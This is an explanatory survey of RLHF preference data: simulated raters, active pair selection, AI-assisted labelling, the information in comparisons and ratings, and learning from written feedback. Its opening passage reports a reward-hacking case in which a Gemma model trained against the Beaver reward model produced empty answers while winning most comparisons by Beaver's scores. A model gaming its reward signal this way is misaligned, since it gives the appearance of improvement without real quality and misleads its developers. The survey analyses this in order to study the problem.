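The simulator that made the choices also calculated the win rates. This treats the four methods equally, but if the simulator favours something that people dislike, such as unnecessary length, learning to produce it would count as an improvement. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly this can go wrong, using a small Gemma model trained on the judgements of a reward model called Beaver. After 500 steps, all 16 sampled answers were empty, yet the model won more than 70% of its comparisons by Beaver's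 scores. The answers printed in the DeepMind paper are coherent, so nothing this extreme seems to have happened there. A second judge, preferably human, could have shown how much of the gain was real.

Asghari and colleagues say they did not intend to give enough detail for others to reproduce their results, and no replication with human raters seems to have appeared. Researchers in this field often simulate human raters because repeated human labelling is expensive. *ActiveDPO* (2025) uses a reward model to label new answers for this reason, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses one to produce up to 300,000 comparisons.

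### Which pairs are worth judging?

Active selection means choosing comparisons for their expected usefulness. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by some of the same DeepMind researchers, found that choosing queries using a reward model's uncertainty required far fewer comparisons. That study improved only the reward model and kept the language model fixed. Asghari and colleagues put the gains from earlier work on active selection at two to five times.

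Other recent results conflict on which pairs to choose, and even on whether choosing helps. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, compared several selection methods on the same prompts, using answers from 30 open models and a language model as the judge. They used each resulting dataset to train a reward model and also to train a policy by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. The table gives the improvement over the starting model, in percentage points.

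| Selection method | Pair chosen for each prompt | Policy, average of four benchmarks | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two answers | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| InfoMax | The pair with the most uncertain outcome | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| DRTS | One answer likely to be good and one likely to be bad | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | The pair that could plausibly have the largest gap in quality | +12.0 | +33.9 |
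| DeltaQwen | Answers from a large and a small Qwen model, with the large model's assumed better | +13.7 | +10.0 |

Comparisons between responses with large gaps in quality produced the best policies. With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons gave a better policy than 60,000 random ones. The saving was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 comparisons to match the score from the full, unselected dataset. DeltaQwen needed no judgements and gave the highest policy average, but its reward model was by far the worst. A developer could therefore conclude that labels were unnecessary or reject the dataset, depending on whether they looked only at the policy or only at the reward model.

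InfoMax is the closest of these methods to DeepMind's. It produced a worse policy than random selection, and its small advantage for the reward model was within the study's noise. This counts against choosing pairs by uncertainty, but InfoMax adds up the uncertainty about each answer's score, whereas DeepMind's method measures uncertainty about which answer is better. If the networks disagree about how good "Positive." is, but each gives "Positive sentiment." nearly the same score as "Positive.", InfoMax can treat the pair as highly uncertain while DeepMind's method finds almost no uncertainty. The training also differed, since Melikidze and colleagues used DPO on other models' answers instead of continually updating a policy on its own answers.

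Oh and colleagues found almost no benefit from active selection when the policy wrote the answers itself. They used DPO to train four models with up to 7 billion parameters. Active selection first chose the prompts on which the policy was most uncertain, then the pairs of answers with the largest estimated gap in reward. In the harmlessness tests judged by GPT-5 mini, random selection gave higher win rates than active selection for all three models tested. For one model, the rates were 85% and 66%. Active selection sometimes prevented a small model from losing general ability, but each cycle took 181 seconds instead of 9.

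The extra 172 seconds matter less when labels are expensive. If the hardware costs $4 an hour, they add about 19 cents, which is a lot for a 51-cent comparison but very little for a $130 expert judgement. A more serious problem is that active selection didn't improve the win rate. However, Oh and colleagues tested only one selection method. It looks for large gaps in quality between answers, and a single model's answers may not differ enough for it to find many.

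Some researchers instead recommend choosing pairs that are nearly tied. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports that this makes the reward model more accurate and improves results when the reward model picks the best of several answers. Both findings could be right, because a close comparison can correct a reward model where its predictions are uncertain, while a policy that learns directly from the pair gets a nearly random signal.

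Uncertainty can also lead a learner to choose uninformative comparisons. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, analyse methods that favour answers whose rewards might turn out to be high. One of their examples has three possible answers, one good and two equally bad. If the learner has not yet compared the bad answers with the good one, both still look promising, so it keeps comparing them with each other. These comparisons never show that both are worse than the good answer. Li and Yan prove that, with a probability of at least 16%, this can continue for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the range of rewards divided by β, the weight of the KL penalty. With a range of 1 and InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the bound is about 10²¹ rounds. The example is deliberately extreme. Their solution is to compare answers from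 successive versions of the policy. DeepMind's method would choose a useful pair here, but only if the good answer appeared among the 16 samples.

Two papers show that existing datasets can contain many redundant comparisons. *Less is More* (2025) selected a tenth of the UltraFeedback dataset, favouring comparisons with large gaps in quality, and improved results on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 by 3% to 8%. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) favoured difficult examples and often matched the results of the full dataset with far fewer comparisons. Both selected from comparisons that already had labels, so they saved training time but not labelling costs.

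### Letting AI label the easy comparisons

Developers can also save human labels by having an AI model label most pairs and asking people only about the ones it probably got wrong. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had a language model label a whole dataset and trained a reward model on those labels. They then looked for pairs where the reward model's scores contradicted the label or only weakly supported it, because the language model's mistakes tended to be among them. They automatically reversed the labels that the scores contradicted most strongly, sent some of the remaining doubtful pairs to people, and repeated the process with the corrected data. On two datasets, one of summaries and one about helpfulness and harmlessness, this matched full human annotation with 6% to 7% of the human effort.

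The method depends on the AI judge being roughly right from the start. If its labels are consistently wrong about what people want, the reward model will learn the same errors and fail to flag them. Xu and colleagues guard against this by asking people to check a sample, less than 0.1% of the data, drawn from the labels that look most reliable.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) combines human and AI labels on a much larger scale. People verified some comparisons under a strict protocol, and language models guided by those human preferences judged many more. The developers also searched for comparisons on which their reward model performed poorly and added them to the training data. The final dataset has 26 million pairs, far more than any of the human datasets described earlier, but a mistake in the human labels can spread to many of the pairs the language models judged.

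## How much a rating or comparison tells the learner

Developers need so many comparisons partly because each one carries very little information. In information theory, a bit is the amount of information needed to settle a question with two equally likely answers. A choice between responses A and B therefore carries at most one bit, even if the labeller spent ten minutes on it.

A label that may be wrong carries less. If labels match the true preference with probability p, and the learner had no idea beforehand which answer was better, each label carries 1 − H(p) bits. H(p) is the entropy, the uncertainty that remains after the learner sees the label:

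H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

For labels that are right 70% of the time, H(p) is 0.88, so each label carries about 1 − 0.88 = 0.12 bit. It takes more than eight to carry as much information as one perfect label. A label also carries less information when the learner could already predict it. If a reward model predicts a choice with 90% confidence and is well calibrated, even a perfect label adds only 0.47 bit on average.

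### Agreement is not accuracy

Researchers can't observe the true preference, so they usually measure how often two people agree. Casper and colleagues collect agreement rates of 63% to 77% from three early RLHF projects, including InstructGPT. Some are between two labellers and others between a labeller and a researcher.

Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is not p in the formula. If each is right 82% of the time and they make mistakes independently, they agree 0.82² + 0.18², or about 70%, of the time. Each label then carries 0.32 bit, nearly three times as much as a label that is right 70% of the time. Under the same assumptions, agreement rates of 63% and 77% correspond to accuracies of about 75% and 87%, or 0.20 and 0.43 bit per label.

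Labellers' mistakes probably aren't independent, though. If two labellers both tend to favour the longer answer, they will agree more often but be no more accurate. Some pairs are also harder than others. Suppose that 40% of pairs are obvious and labellers guess on the rest. Two labellers would again agree 70% of the time, but each would be right only 70% of the time. Even so, a learner that knew which pairs were obvious would get a full bit from each of those, or 0.4 bit per label on average. An agreement rate is therefore only a rough guide to how much information the labels provide.

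### Rankings contain fewer bits than pairs

Ranking N answers yields N(N − 1)/2 comparisons, or 36 for nine answers, while rating them yields only N scores. Chaudhari and colleagues count this as an advantage of rankings. But the comparisons overlap, because if A beats B and B beats C, the ranking already implies that A beats C. N answers can appear in only N! orders, so a ranking carries at most log₂(N!) bits, or about 18.5 bits for nine answers.

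Rankings still carry more per answer read than single comparisons do, as these upper limits show.

| Judgement | Answers read | Maximum information | Maximum per answer read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two answers | 2 | 1 bit | 0.5 bit |
| Choice between two answers on an 8-point scale | 2 | 3 bits | 1.5 bits |
| Ranking of four answers | 4 | 4.6 bits | 1.1 bits |
| Ranking of nine answers | 9 | 18.5 bits | 2.1 bits |
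| Rating of one answer from 1 to 7 | 1 | 2.8 bits | 2.8 bits |

Real judgements fall well short of these limits. A rating carries 2.8 bits only if the labeller uses all seven scores equally often and never makes a mistake. If half of the ratings are 5 and the rest are split evenly between 4 and 6, the limit drops to 1.5 bits.

Developers also discard some of the information labellers provide. According to Lambert's *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, labellers for an early version of Claude compared answers on an eight-point scale, which shows how much better one answer is. But almost everyone reduces comparisons to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, which discards up to two of the three bits an eight-point rating can carry.

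InstructGPT's rankings yielded up to 1.2 million pairs but contained at most 610,000 bits of information, or 76 kilobytes, about the size of a 12,000-word plain-text file.

### Recovering strength from inconsistent choices

A plain choice between two answers doesn't record how much better one is. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives two examples. In the first, a user asks about common data structures. One answer lists and explains them, and the other is only the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". In the second, both answers explain the term "nuclear family", but one is more formal and informative. A plain comparison records each improvement as one win, although the labellers valued the first at nearly 50 times the second.

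Whitfill and Slocum prove that it can be impossible to choose the best model from comparisons alone. Suppose one model gives the better answer to a medical question and another gives the better answer to a question about wording. Two people could agree on both comparisons but disagree about which question matters more. They would give identical labels but prefer different models, so no algorithm that uses only the labels could choose the preferred model for each of them.

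The proof assumes noise-free labels. In the Bradley-Terry model, however, noise carries information about strength of preference, because a more lopsided split of choices implies a larger reward gap. If a share P of labellers choose A over B, the gap is the log-odds of that choice, log[P / (1 − P)]. Most datasets contain only one comparison of each pair, as Whitfill and Slocum point out, so the reward model has to estimate P from choices between similar answers.

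*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) cites a proof that unlimited comparisons reveal every reward up to an additive constant if people's choices follow the formula exactly. The constant doesn't affect which policy is best.

The method would stop working, however, if people never made mistakes. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) explains that noisy comparisons contain information about the size of rewards, while noiseless ones show only their order. Nearly everyone would choose an answer without an obvious spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and accurate medical advice over dangerous advice if they could tell the difference. The Bradley-Terry model would therefore treat these improvements as equally large.

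When labels are perfectly consistent, training can always reduce the loss by widening the estimated gap between the two answers' rewards. The loss is 0.0067 at a gap of 5 and 0.000045 at a gap of 10. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* that the resulting estimate depends on limits built into the reward model, not on how strongly anyone preferred the better answer.

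Knowing only how people rank outcomes can lead to bad decisions under risk. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives the example of a safe option worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning a prize and losing 10. Error-free comparisons show that people prefer the prize to the safe option and the safe option to the loss, but not whether the prize is worth more than 10, which determines whether the gamble is worth taking.

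### When inconsistency has another cause

The method also fails when labels are inconsistent for reasons unrelated to how strongly labellers prefer an option. Casper and colleagues imagine an option A that labellers always value at 1, and an option B that they value at 10 on the 40% of examples where they notice its merits and at 0 on the rest. Labellers therefore choose A 60% of the time, and the Bradley-Terry model scores A 0.41 higher than B, even though labellers value B at 4 on average, four times as much as A. Collecting more comparisons would only make the learner more certain of this wrong ranking.

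Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, generalises this problem by writing the log-odds of a choice as

η + β × (true reward gap)

Here β measures how much attention the labeller gives to what matters (unrelated to the β of the KL penalty), and η is a bias towards one answer, for instance because of its format. An even split between two answers can mean that they are equally good or that labellers missed an important difference. Xing proves that no number of choices is enough on its own to separate reward, attention and bias.

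Suppose two answers about a drug differ only in the dose, and one dose is dangerous. If one labeller in ten spots the error and the others guess, 55% will choose the safe answer. The estimated reward gap is 0.2, the same as for two answers of nearly equal quality. Each label provides only 0.007 bit. A specialist who is right 95% of the time provides 0.71 bit, about as much as 100 of the other labels. At the wages used earlier, ten minutes of the specialist's time costs $16, while 100 crowd judgements cost $30. If the dangerous answer sounds more confident, the guesses may favour it, and extra crowd labels would then make the result worse.

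Xing's analysis also suggests a problem with active selection. The pairs whose outcomes are hardest to predict may be the ones on which labellers are guessing, so asking about them again would add little. Better tools or more time could help labellers notice the difference between the two options.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives a condition under which the Bradley-Terry model is guaranteed to fit. For each prompt, the chosen and rejected answers must be drawn independently from two separate sources. An answer's score is then the logarithm of the ratio between its frequency among chosen answers and its frequency among rejected ones. Developers may violate this condition when they make the chosen answer by editing the rejected one.

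If choices don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, training finds the closest approximation the model allows. In an experiment with artificial data, Pukdee and colleagues trained on 131,072 comparisons. The learned probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when choices followed the model and 6.6 points when they did not. More data would not have removed all of the 6.6-point error.

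### Are ratings better?

Ratings record the strength of a preference directly. In Casper and colleagues' example, ratings would average 1 for A and 4 for B, and the learner would correctly choose B. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) add that ratings can show that both options are bad, which a comparison can't. This is useful to a developer who wants to know where the model performs badly. It matters less for training the policy, because adding a constant to the reward of every answer to one prompt doesn't change which answer is best.

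The main problem with ratings is calibration, since one labeller's 5 may be another's 7. If answer A deserves one point more than answer B, but a strict labeller rates A and a lenient one rates B, the two ratings may be equal. A comparison avoids this because the same person judges both answers. Casper and colleagues also report that ratings vary more between people and take more effort than comparisons, and that they depend on the order in which people see the examples. A reward model trained on ratings can learn the reverse of the true order when common assumptions about rating scales are wrong.

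The evidence against ratings is mixed. Chaudhari and colleagues cite a study in which labellers agreed no more with each other when making comparisons than when giving ratings. Kharyal and colleagues cite another in which people found ratings less effort than comparisons. In their own study, eight people rated clips of simulated robots and reported an average workload of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. The participants gave only ratings, so the study doesn't show whether ratings are easier than comparisons, and clips of robots may be simpler to judge than legal advice. Participants could choose how many rating categories to use, and their choices ranged from 4 to 12.

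Kharyal and colleagues' method uses only the order of the categories. It takes one clip from each category and trains the reward model to rank them correctly, without assuming that the categories are evenly spaced. This makes the method less sensitive to differences in how people use the scale, but it discards some of the information about strength.

Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers to compare pairs of answers and say how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. They collected more than 25,000 prices and put them on a common scale by dividing each by the standard deviation of that labeller's prices. The labellers estimated that naming a price took 6% to 10% longer than just choosing the better answer, which would add five to nine seconds to a 90-second comparison. No money changed hands, so the prices may not reflect what people would actually pay.

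Training on the prices changed what the model learned more than it changed its overall accuracy. On new pairs, the model favoured the better answer 51.6% of the time, compared with 51.1% for a model trained on plain choices. When Whitfill and Slocum weighted the pairs by price, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. The model trained on prices did worse on differences of style, at 55.6% compared with 66.7%. Its win rate on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard rose from 3.8% to 5.9%, a large relative gain for a weak model. Asking labellers how strongly they prefer an answer seems worth a few seconds, but these results come from only five labellers and one small model.

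### Averaging over people who disagree

So far, "the true preference" has meant one preference that everyone shares, but labellers may also disagree because they want different things. Standard RLHF treats such differences as noise, and Casper and colleagues object that the majority's preferences then override everyone else's.

Suppose labellers choose between two answers, and 55% firmly prefer A while 45% firmly prefer B. The Bradley-Terry model estimates a reward gap of 0.2, as if everyone slightly preferred A. Under InstructGPT's KL penalty, unlimited training would multiply the odds of A over B by about 23,000, so the 45% who prefer B would almost never get it.

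With three or more answers, a reward model can score one answer highest even though most people prefer another. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that preference learning combines differing judgements by Borda count, a voting rule that favours options with a high average win rate against the others. Suppose 55% of people rank three answers A, B, C and 45% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others by 55% to 45%, but everyone prefers B to C. If each pair appears equally often in the data, B wins 72.5% of its comparisons and A wins 55%, so the reward model scores B highest.

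*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known failure of Borda count, because A would beat either alternative in a vote. B may still be the better choice, since everyone ranks it first or second, while 45% rank A last. More troubling, the result depends on which comparisons developers happened to collect. If nobody had compared B with C, A would have scored highest.

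Uneven attention can have the same effect even when everyone wants the same thing. Xing gives an example in which A is better than B, B is better than C, and the majority chooses the better option in every pair. In one version, 60% choose A over B, 60% choose A over C, and 88% choose B over C, where the difference is easier to see. B's average win rate is 64% and A's is 60%, so the Bradley-Terry model ranks B first.

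The average of several labellers' ratings may match nobody's wishes. Suppose half of the labellers rate a short story about a bear 7 and a long one 1, while the other half do the opposite. Both stories average 4, so a medium-length story that everyone rates 5 has the highest average, although it is nobody's favourite. Chaudhari and colleagues argue that a reward model should instead predict a distribution of scores, which would show the disagreement. Developers would still have to decide whom to satisfy, or train the policy to adapt to each user.

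Xing measured how well single scores describe real votes, using 15,001 votes comparing 32 language models on the public site Chatbot Arena. If each model has one score, the gap between the first and third of any three models must equal the sum of the two gaps between neighbours. Departures from this rule made up 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with 2.5% expected by chance. The difference is statistically significant, but using single scores lost only about 0.003 bit per vote. Because the votes combine many people and prompts, much larger disagreements about particular answers could cancel out in the totals.

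### Can many labels reveal a reason?

A comparison also leaves out the labeller's reasons. Chaudhari and colleagues describe a labeller who rejects a model's humorous story involving two people and a particular profession. The labeller may object to all humour, to humour about professions, or to putting individuals in funny stories. The rejection is consistent with all three objections, and a learner that infers the wrong one will make mistakes on other prompts.

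Defenders of comparisons can reply that the learner can work out the reason from several labels. If labellers also reject jokes about professions that mention no individuals, the third rule is wrong. If they accept jokes about the weather, the first is wrong too. Choosing among three equally likely rules takes 1.58 bits, so two well-chosen labels are enough if both are certain to be right. If labels are right 82% of the time, it would take at least five. More complicated reasons need few extra bits, since 20 bits can single out one rule from a million, and 100,000 labels with 82% accuracy could carry up to 32,000 bits.

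This works only if the features that might explain a choice sometimes occur separately in the data. If every joke in the dataset is about named members of a profession, the three rules predict the same labels, and more comparisons of the same kind won't distinguish between them. Developers can write pairs that differ in only one respect, or collect enough varied pairs that other differences, such as length and tone, average out.

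Pukdee and colleagues measure this variety with a quantity called connectivity. For any two scoring functions the reward model could learn, they divide how much the functions differ on the pairs people compared by how much they differ on the answers the reward model will later score. Connectivity is the lowest such ratio. It is zero if two functions fit the comparisons equally well but rank new answers differently, as the rules about jokes can. Ranking new answers correctly also requires true reward gaps large enough that small errors don't reverse the order.

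To test the connectivity measure, Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets and evaluated them on general chat comparisons from UltraFeedback. The model trained on SHP was 78% accurate. Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data had about a fifth of SHP's connectivity and gave 74% accuracy, while SafeRLHF had about an eighteenth and gave 75%. UltraFeedback's own training data had lower connectivity than SHP but gave 82%, because its reward gaps were larger. Connectivity is therefore a useful warning sign, but it doesn't predict accuracy precisely.

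Choosing pairs with large gaps in quality can reduce this variety. Many developers generate N answers to a prompt and pair the best with the worst or with a random one. Pukdee and colleagues show that a larger N widens the gaps but leaves fewer comparisons between middling answers. They recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a smaller one when labels are plentiful. In the ActiveUltraFeedback experiments, always preferring a large model's answer to a small model's produced a good policy but a poor reward model, and the same trade-off may help explain this result.

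Developers can deliberately vary only the features they have thought of, and they may not guess why a labeller rejected the joke. A labeller who can write a comment could give the reason in one sentence.

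## Feedback that states its reasons

A labeller who rejects answer B might write, "The story never brings the bear home." This comment identifies the fault and suggests how to fix it, while choosing A over B gives at most one bit of information. But an ordinary reward model outputs one number per answer, and its loss function has no term for written comments, so researchers have developed other ways to train on them.

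### Imitating a revised answer

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, had a language model revise its faulty answers. Given the prompt, the answer and a person's comment, the model wrote five revisions and rated how well each followed the comment. The researchers then fine-tuned a model to write the best revision from the prompt alone. In the bear example, it would learn to bring the bear home without the comment.

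The experiment used 5,000 Reddit posts. For each post, a paid rater compared two summaries, commented on the most important fault in a third, and wrote an ideal summary. A comparison took 61.5 seconds on average, a comment 182.5 seconds and a summary 195.5 seconds. Commenting took about three times as long as comparing and only 7% less time than writing a summary. The summaries were at most 48 tokens long, so comments would probably save more time on longer answers.

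Human judges preferred the resulting model's summaries to human-written ones 31.3% of the time, compared with 28.9% for a model fine-tuned on the raters' own summaries. Each figure has a standard error of 1.7 points, so the difference may be chance. Scheurer and colleagues also trained a reward model on comparisons between summaries. Using it to pick the best of 64 summaries beat every fine-tuned model. When it picked from 64 summaries by the model trained on revisions, the win rate was 50.8%, about level with human writers, which suggests that comments and comparisons provided different information.

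The comments may have contributed less than these results suggest. Judges preferred the revised summary to the original 59.4% of the time when the model revised it without seeing a comment, and 63.9% of the time when the model saw one. A revision as good as the original would score 50%, so about two-thirds of the improvement needed no human comment.

The method also depends on the model's ability to follow criticism. When asked to remove particular offensive words from a sentence, the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time, and a 6.7-billion-parameter version succeeded 8.2% of the time. Much smaller models can now use feedback, which has made the more recent methods practical.

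### Putting the comment before the answer

Imitating revisions discards the faulty answer. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards*, keep it. They place each comment before the prompt and train the model to produce the answer that received it. The model learns which answers tend to attract which comments, and a user can then ask for a good answer by putting a favourable comment in front of the prompt. They call the result a feedback-conditional policy. In the ideal case it follows Bayes' rule:

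π(y | x, c) is proportional to π₀(y | x) · P(c | x, y)

Here c is the comment, and P(c | x, y) is the chance that answer y to prompt x receives it. Suppose the reference model writes answer A 10% of the time and B 90% of the time, and that 80% of readers would call A "complete and well told" but only 10% would say this of B. Multiplying each answer's probability by its chance of receiving the comment gives 0.08 for A and 0.09 for B. Asking for a story that is "complete and well told" therefore raises A's probability from 10% to 0.08/0.17, or about 47%. RLHF would reach the same policy with unlimited training if the reward were the logarithm of P(c | x, y) and β were 1.

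After this stage, the model answers new prompts that come with favourable comments, receives fresh comments on those answers, and trains on them too. Luo and colleagues tested the method on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. The model learned what the comments meant. On the mathematics benchmark MATH500, it got 68.5% right with a favourable comment in front and 17.1% with one that called the answer incoherent and incomplete.

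They compared the method with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and rewards each one relative to the group's average. The two methods raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by almost the same amount, from 27.0% to 38.7% with comments and to 38.4% with GRPO. GPT-5-nano both wrote the comments and gave the scores that GRPO used, so this is a fairly direct comparison of written feedback with numerical scores.

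The method also used more numerical information than the paper's title suggests. Luo and colleagues chose the first training examples by whether the answers were correct, and used GPT-5-nano's scores to identify favourable comments. Favourable comments that praised concise answers made the model's answers progressively shorter and training unstable, until the researchers removed comments about length.

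### Improving the first attempt

A model can also try again after reading a critique. Ordinary multi-turn reinforcement learning maximises the average of R(y₀) + R(y₁), where R is the reward, y₀ is the first attempt and y₁ is the second. But people usually want a good answer the first time, when there is no critique to read. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore aim to maximise only the average reward of answers to the original prompt x₀. They call this setting RL from Text Feedback.

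The model can increase the sum of the two rewards by getting better at using critiques, but this skill helps little when it has no critique to use. In Knights and Knaves, one of the tests, the model must work out which of five people always tell the truth and which always lie. Multi-turn training raised accuracy on the second attempt from 11.9% to 63.6%. Accuracy on the first attempt reached only 35.2%, slightly below the 37.3% from ordinary single-attempt training.

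Song and colleagues propose two solutions. Self-distillation trains the model to produce the second attempt in response to the original prompt. The update changes the log-probability log π(y₁ | x₀) in proportion to

R(y₁) − average R(y₀)

Suppose one of eight first attempts is right and, after critiques, all eight second attempts are right. Subtracting the average reward of the first attempts gives each second attempt a signal of 1 − 0.125 = 0.875. Subtracting the average reward of the second attempts instead would give zero, and the model would learn nothing from the successful critiques.

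Training on y₁ can introduce bias, because the model wrote it after reading a critique and might have been very unlikely to write it otherwise. An exact correction would multiply each update by the ratio of the two probabilities. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, the average logarithm of this ratio was 142, which corresponds to a factor of about 10⁶². Song and colleagues left the correction out and accepted some bias, which worked better than either of the partial corrections they tried.

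In their other method, feedback modelling, the model does ordinary multi-turn training and also learns to predict the critique from the prompt and the answer. For answer B, it would learn to predict the criticism that the bear never gets home. This helps most when success is rare. If one answer in a thousand is right, a learner with only right-or-wrong rewards needs roughly a thousand answers to tell which way to adjust, while a learner that also gets critiques can learn from any wrong answer.

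The table shows first-attempt results for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The figures are percentages correct, except for the stories, which a language model scored from 1 to 10.

| Test | Before training | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Shortest path through a grid | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
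| Binary Matrix (distances in a grid) | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| MATH500, after training on DeepMath | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| LitBench stories | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

The gains over GRPO are very large on two of the puzzles and modest in mathematics, where the test problems differ more from the training problems. Binary Matrix is an exception to the rule about multi-turn training, because there multi-turn training alone raised first-attempt accuracy to 95%.

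Song and colleagues tested whether the content of the critiques mattered by replacing each one with a sentence saying only whether the answer was correct. Self-distillation then did worse. This seems to conflict with Luo and colleagues' finding that words and scores were about equally useful. The difference is probably due to how much help the critiques gave. The critic was another Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, about 29 times as many as the learner, and it was instructed to give concrete hints. In one printed example it listed every square on a route through the grid, and in another it gave the correct total for a sum. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a stronger model passing on solutions. The main comparison has no baseline trained directly on the larger model's solutions, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from them.

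### Rereading the answer with the comment in view

Self-Distillation Policy Optimisation (SDPO) needs neither a revision nor a stronger model. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, keep the original answer and recalculate the probability of each token as if the model had already read the feedback. The training signal for token yₜ is

log [π(yₜ | x, f, earlier tokens) / π(yₜ | x, earlier tokens)]

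where f is the feedback. If the feedback lowers a token's probability from 90% to 9%, the signal is −2.3, and if the probability doesn't change, the signal is zero. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model includes n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The signal is close to zero across most of the code and strongly negative at the mistake. One comment about the whole answer thus becomes a separate signal for each token.

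On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, SDPO reached 48.8% accuracy and GRPO 41.2%. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated answers. When a task provides no written feedback, SDPO can instead use one of the model's own correct answers to the same question. With this approach, it averaged 70.2% on science questions and tool use, compared with 66.6% for GRPO, though GRPO scored higher in biology. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) repeated the programming comparison in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* and found a similar gap, 46.7% to 40.5%.

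SDPO trains the model to move towards its feedback-informed version, and relies on the model doing better with feedback than without it. Agrawal and colleagues also prove that this training can lower the average reward even when that condition holds. Suppose there are three possible answers, with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. Without feedback, the model gives them probabilities of 1%, 50% and 49%, for an average reward of 0.26. With feedback, the probabilities are 50%, 1% and 49%, for an average of 0.505. SDPO's basic loss sharply lowers the probability of the middle answer, and the lost probability has to go to the other two. In an idealised small step, about 94% of it goes to the answer with zero reward, because the best answer is still so rare, and the average reward falls.

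If the feedback-informed version stayed fixed, enough of these steps would eventually reach it and the reward would recover. In practice, it usually changes as the policy does. Agrawal and colleagues saw SDPO's best-of-16 score in biology drop sharply after about 100 training steps. Their alternative, DistIL, raises each token's probability in proportion to the probability the feedback-informed version assigns it. It also accounts for how early tokens lead to disagreements later in the answer. For a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, average accuracy in four sciences was 76.1% with DistIL and 73.0% with SDPO. The improvement in programming was small, with DistIL scoring 48.2% and SDPO 46.7%.

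### Critiques inside the reward model

Developers can also keep the usual pipeline and have the reward model write a critique before it gives a score. Writing the critique first may help the model detect faults it would otherwise miss, and people can read the critique and object to it. But the policy usually learns only from the score. Luo and colleagues point out that two different critiques, "redundant but correct" and "compact but has many typos", could both become a score of 0.8.

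Their GRPO runs used a judge of this kind, GPT-5-nano, which wrote one comment in the style of an ordinary user and another in the style of a professional reviewer before giving a score. Training with this judge raised average accuracy in mathematics from 27.0% to 38.4%. The main comparison didn't include a judge that scored answers without writing comments first, so it doesn't show whether the critiques made the scores more accurate. A convincing critique can also accompany a wrong score.

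### Who wrote the feedback?

Most of the recent gains come from feedback that no person wrote. One exception is *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), which uses the messages that real users sent after reading a chatbot's answer. Such a message may point out a mistake or an ignored instruction. The method compares the model's token probabilities with and without the user's message, much as SDPO does with program errors. Training on conversations from the WildChat dataset improved results on standard alignment and instruction-following benchmarks without reducing other abilities. These messages cost nothing to collect, but dissatisfied users may leave without saying why.

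People also supplied the words in Torne, Mahajan and colleagues' *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026). Annotators watched two attempts at a task such as setting a table, named the criteria that mattered to them, such as speed or carefulness, and chose the better attempt on each. The reward model takes the name of a criterion as text and applies the Bradley-Terry model to that criterion alone. A fast but careless attempt can therefore win on speed and lose on carefulness, whereas a single overall choice would not show both results. Across six tasks, the method did 38 percentage points better than methods that used success labels or overall preferences. This is strong evidence that naming criteria helps with robots, but it may not help as much with text.

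| Method | Source of the feedback | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating revisions | Paid raters | Human judges |
| Feedback-conditional policy | GPT-5-nano | Mainly known correct answers |
| RL from Text Feedback | A Qwen model with 235 billion parameters | Known correct answers, and language models for writing |
| SDPO | Program errors and the model's own correct answers | Unit tests and known correct answers |
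| DistIL | As for SDPO, plus reference solutions | Unit tests and known correct answers |
| Learning from follow-up messages | Chatbot users | Standard benchmarks |
| Freeform Preference Learning | Human annotators | Performance on robot tasks |

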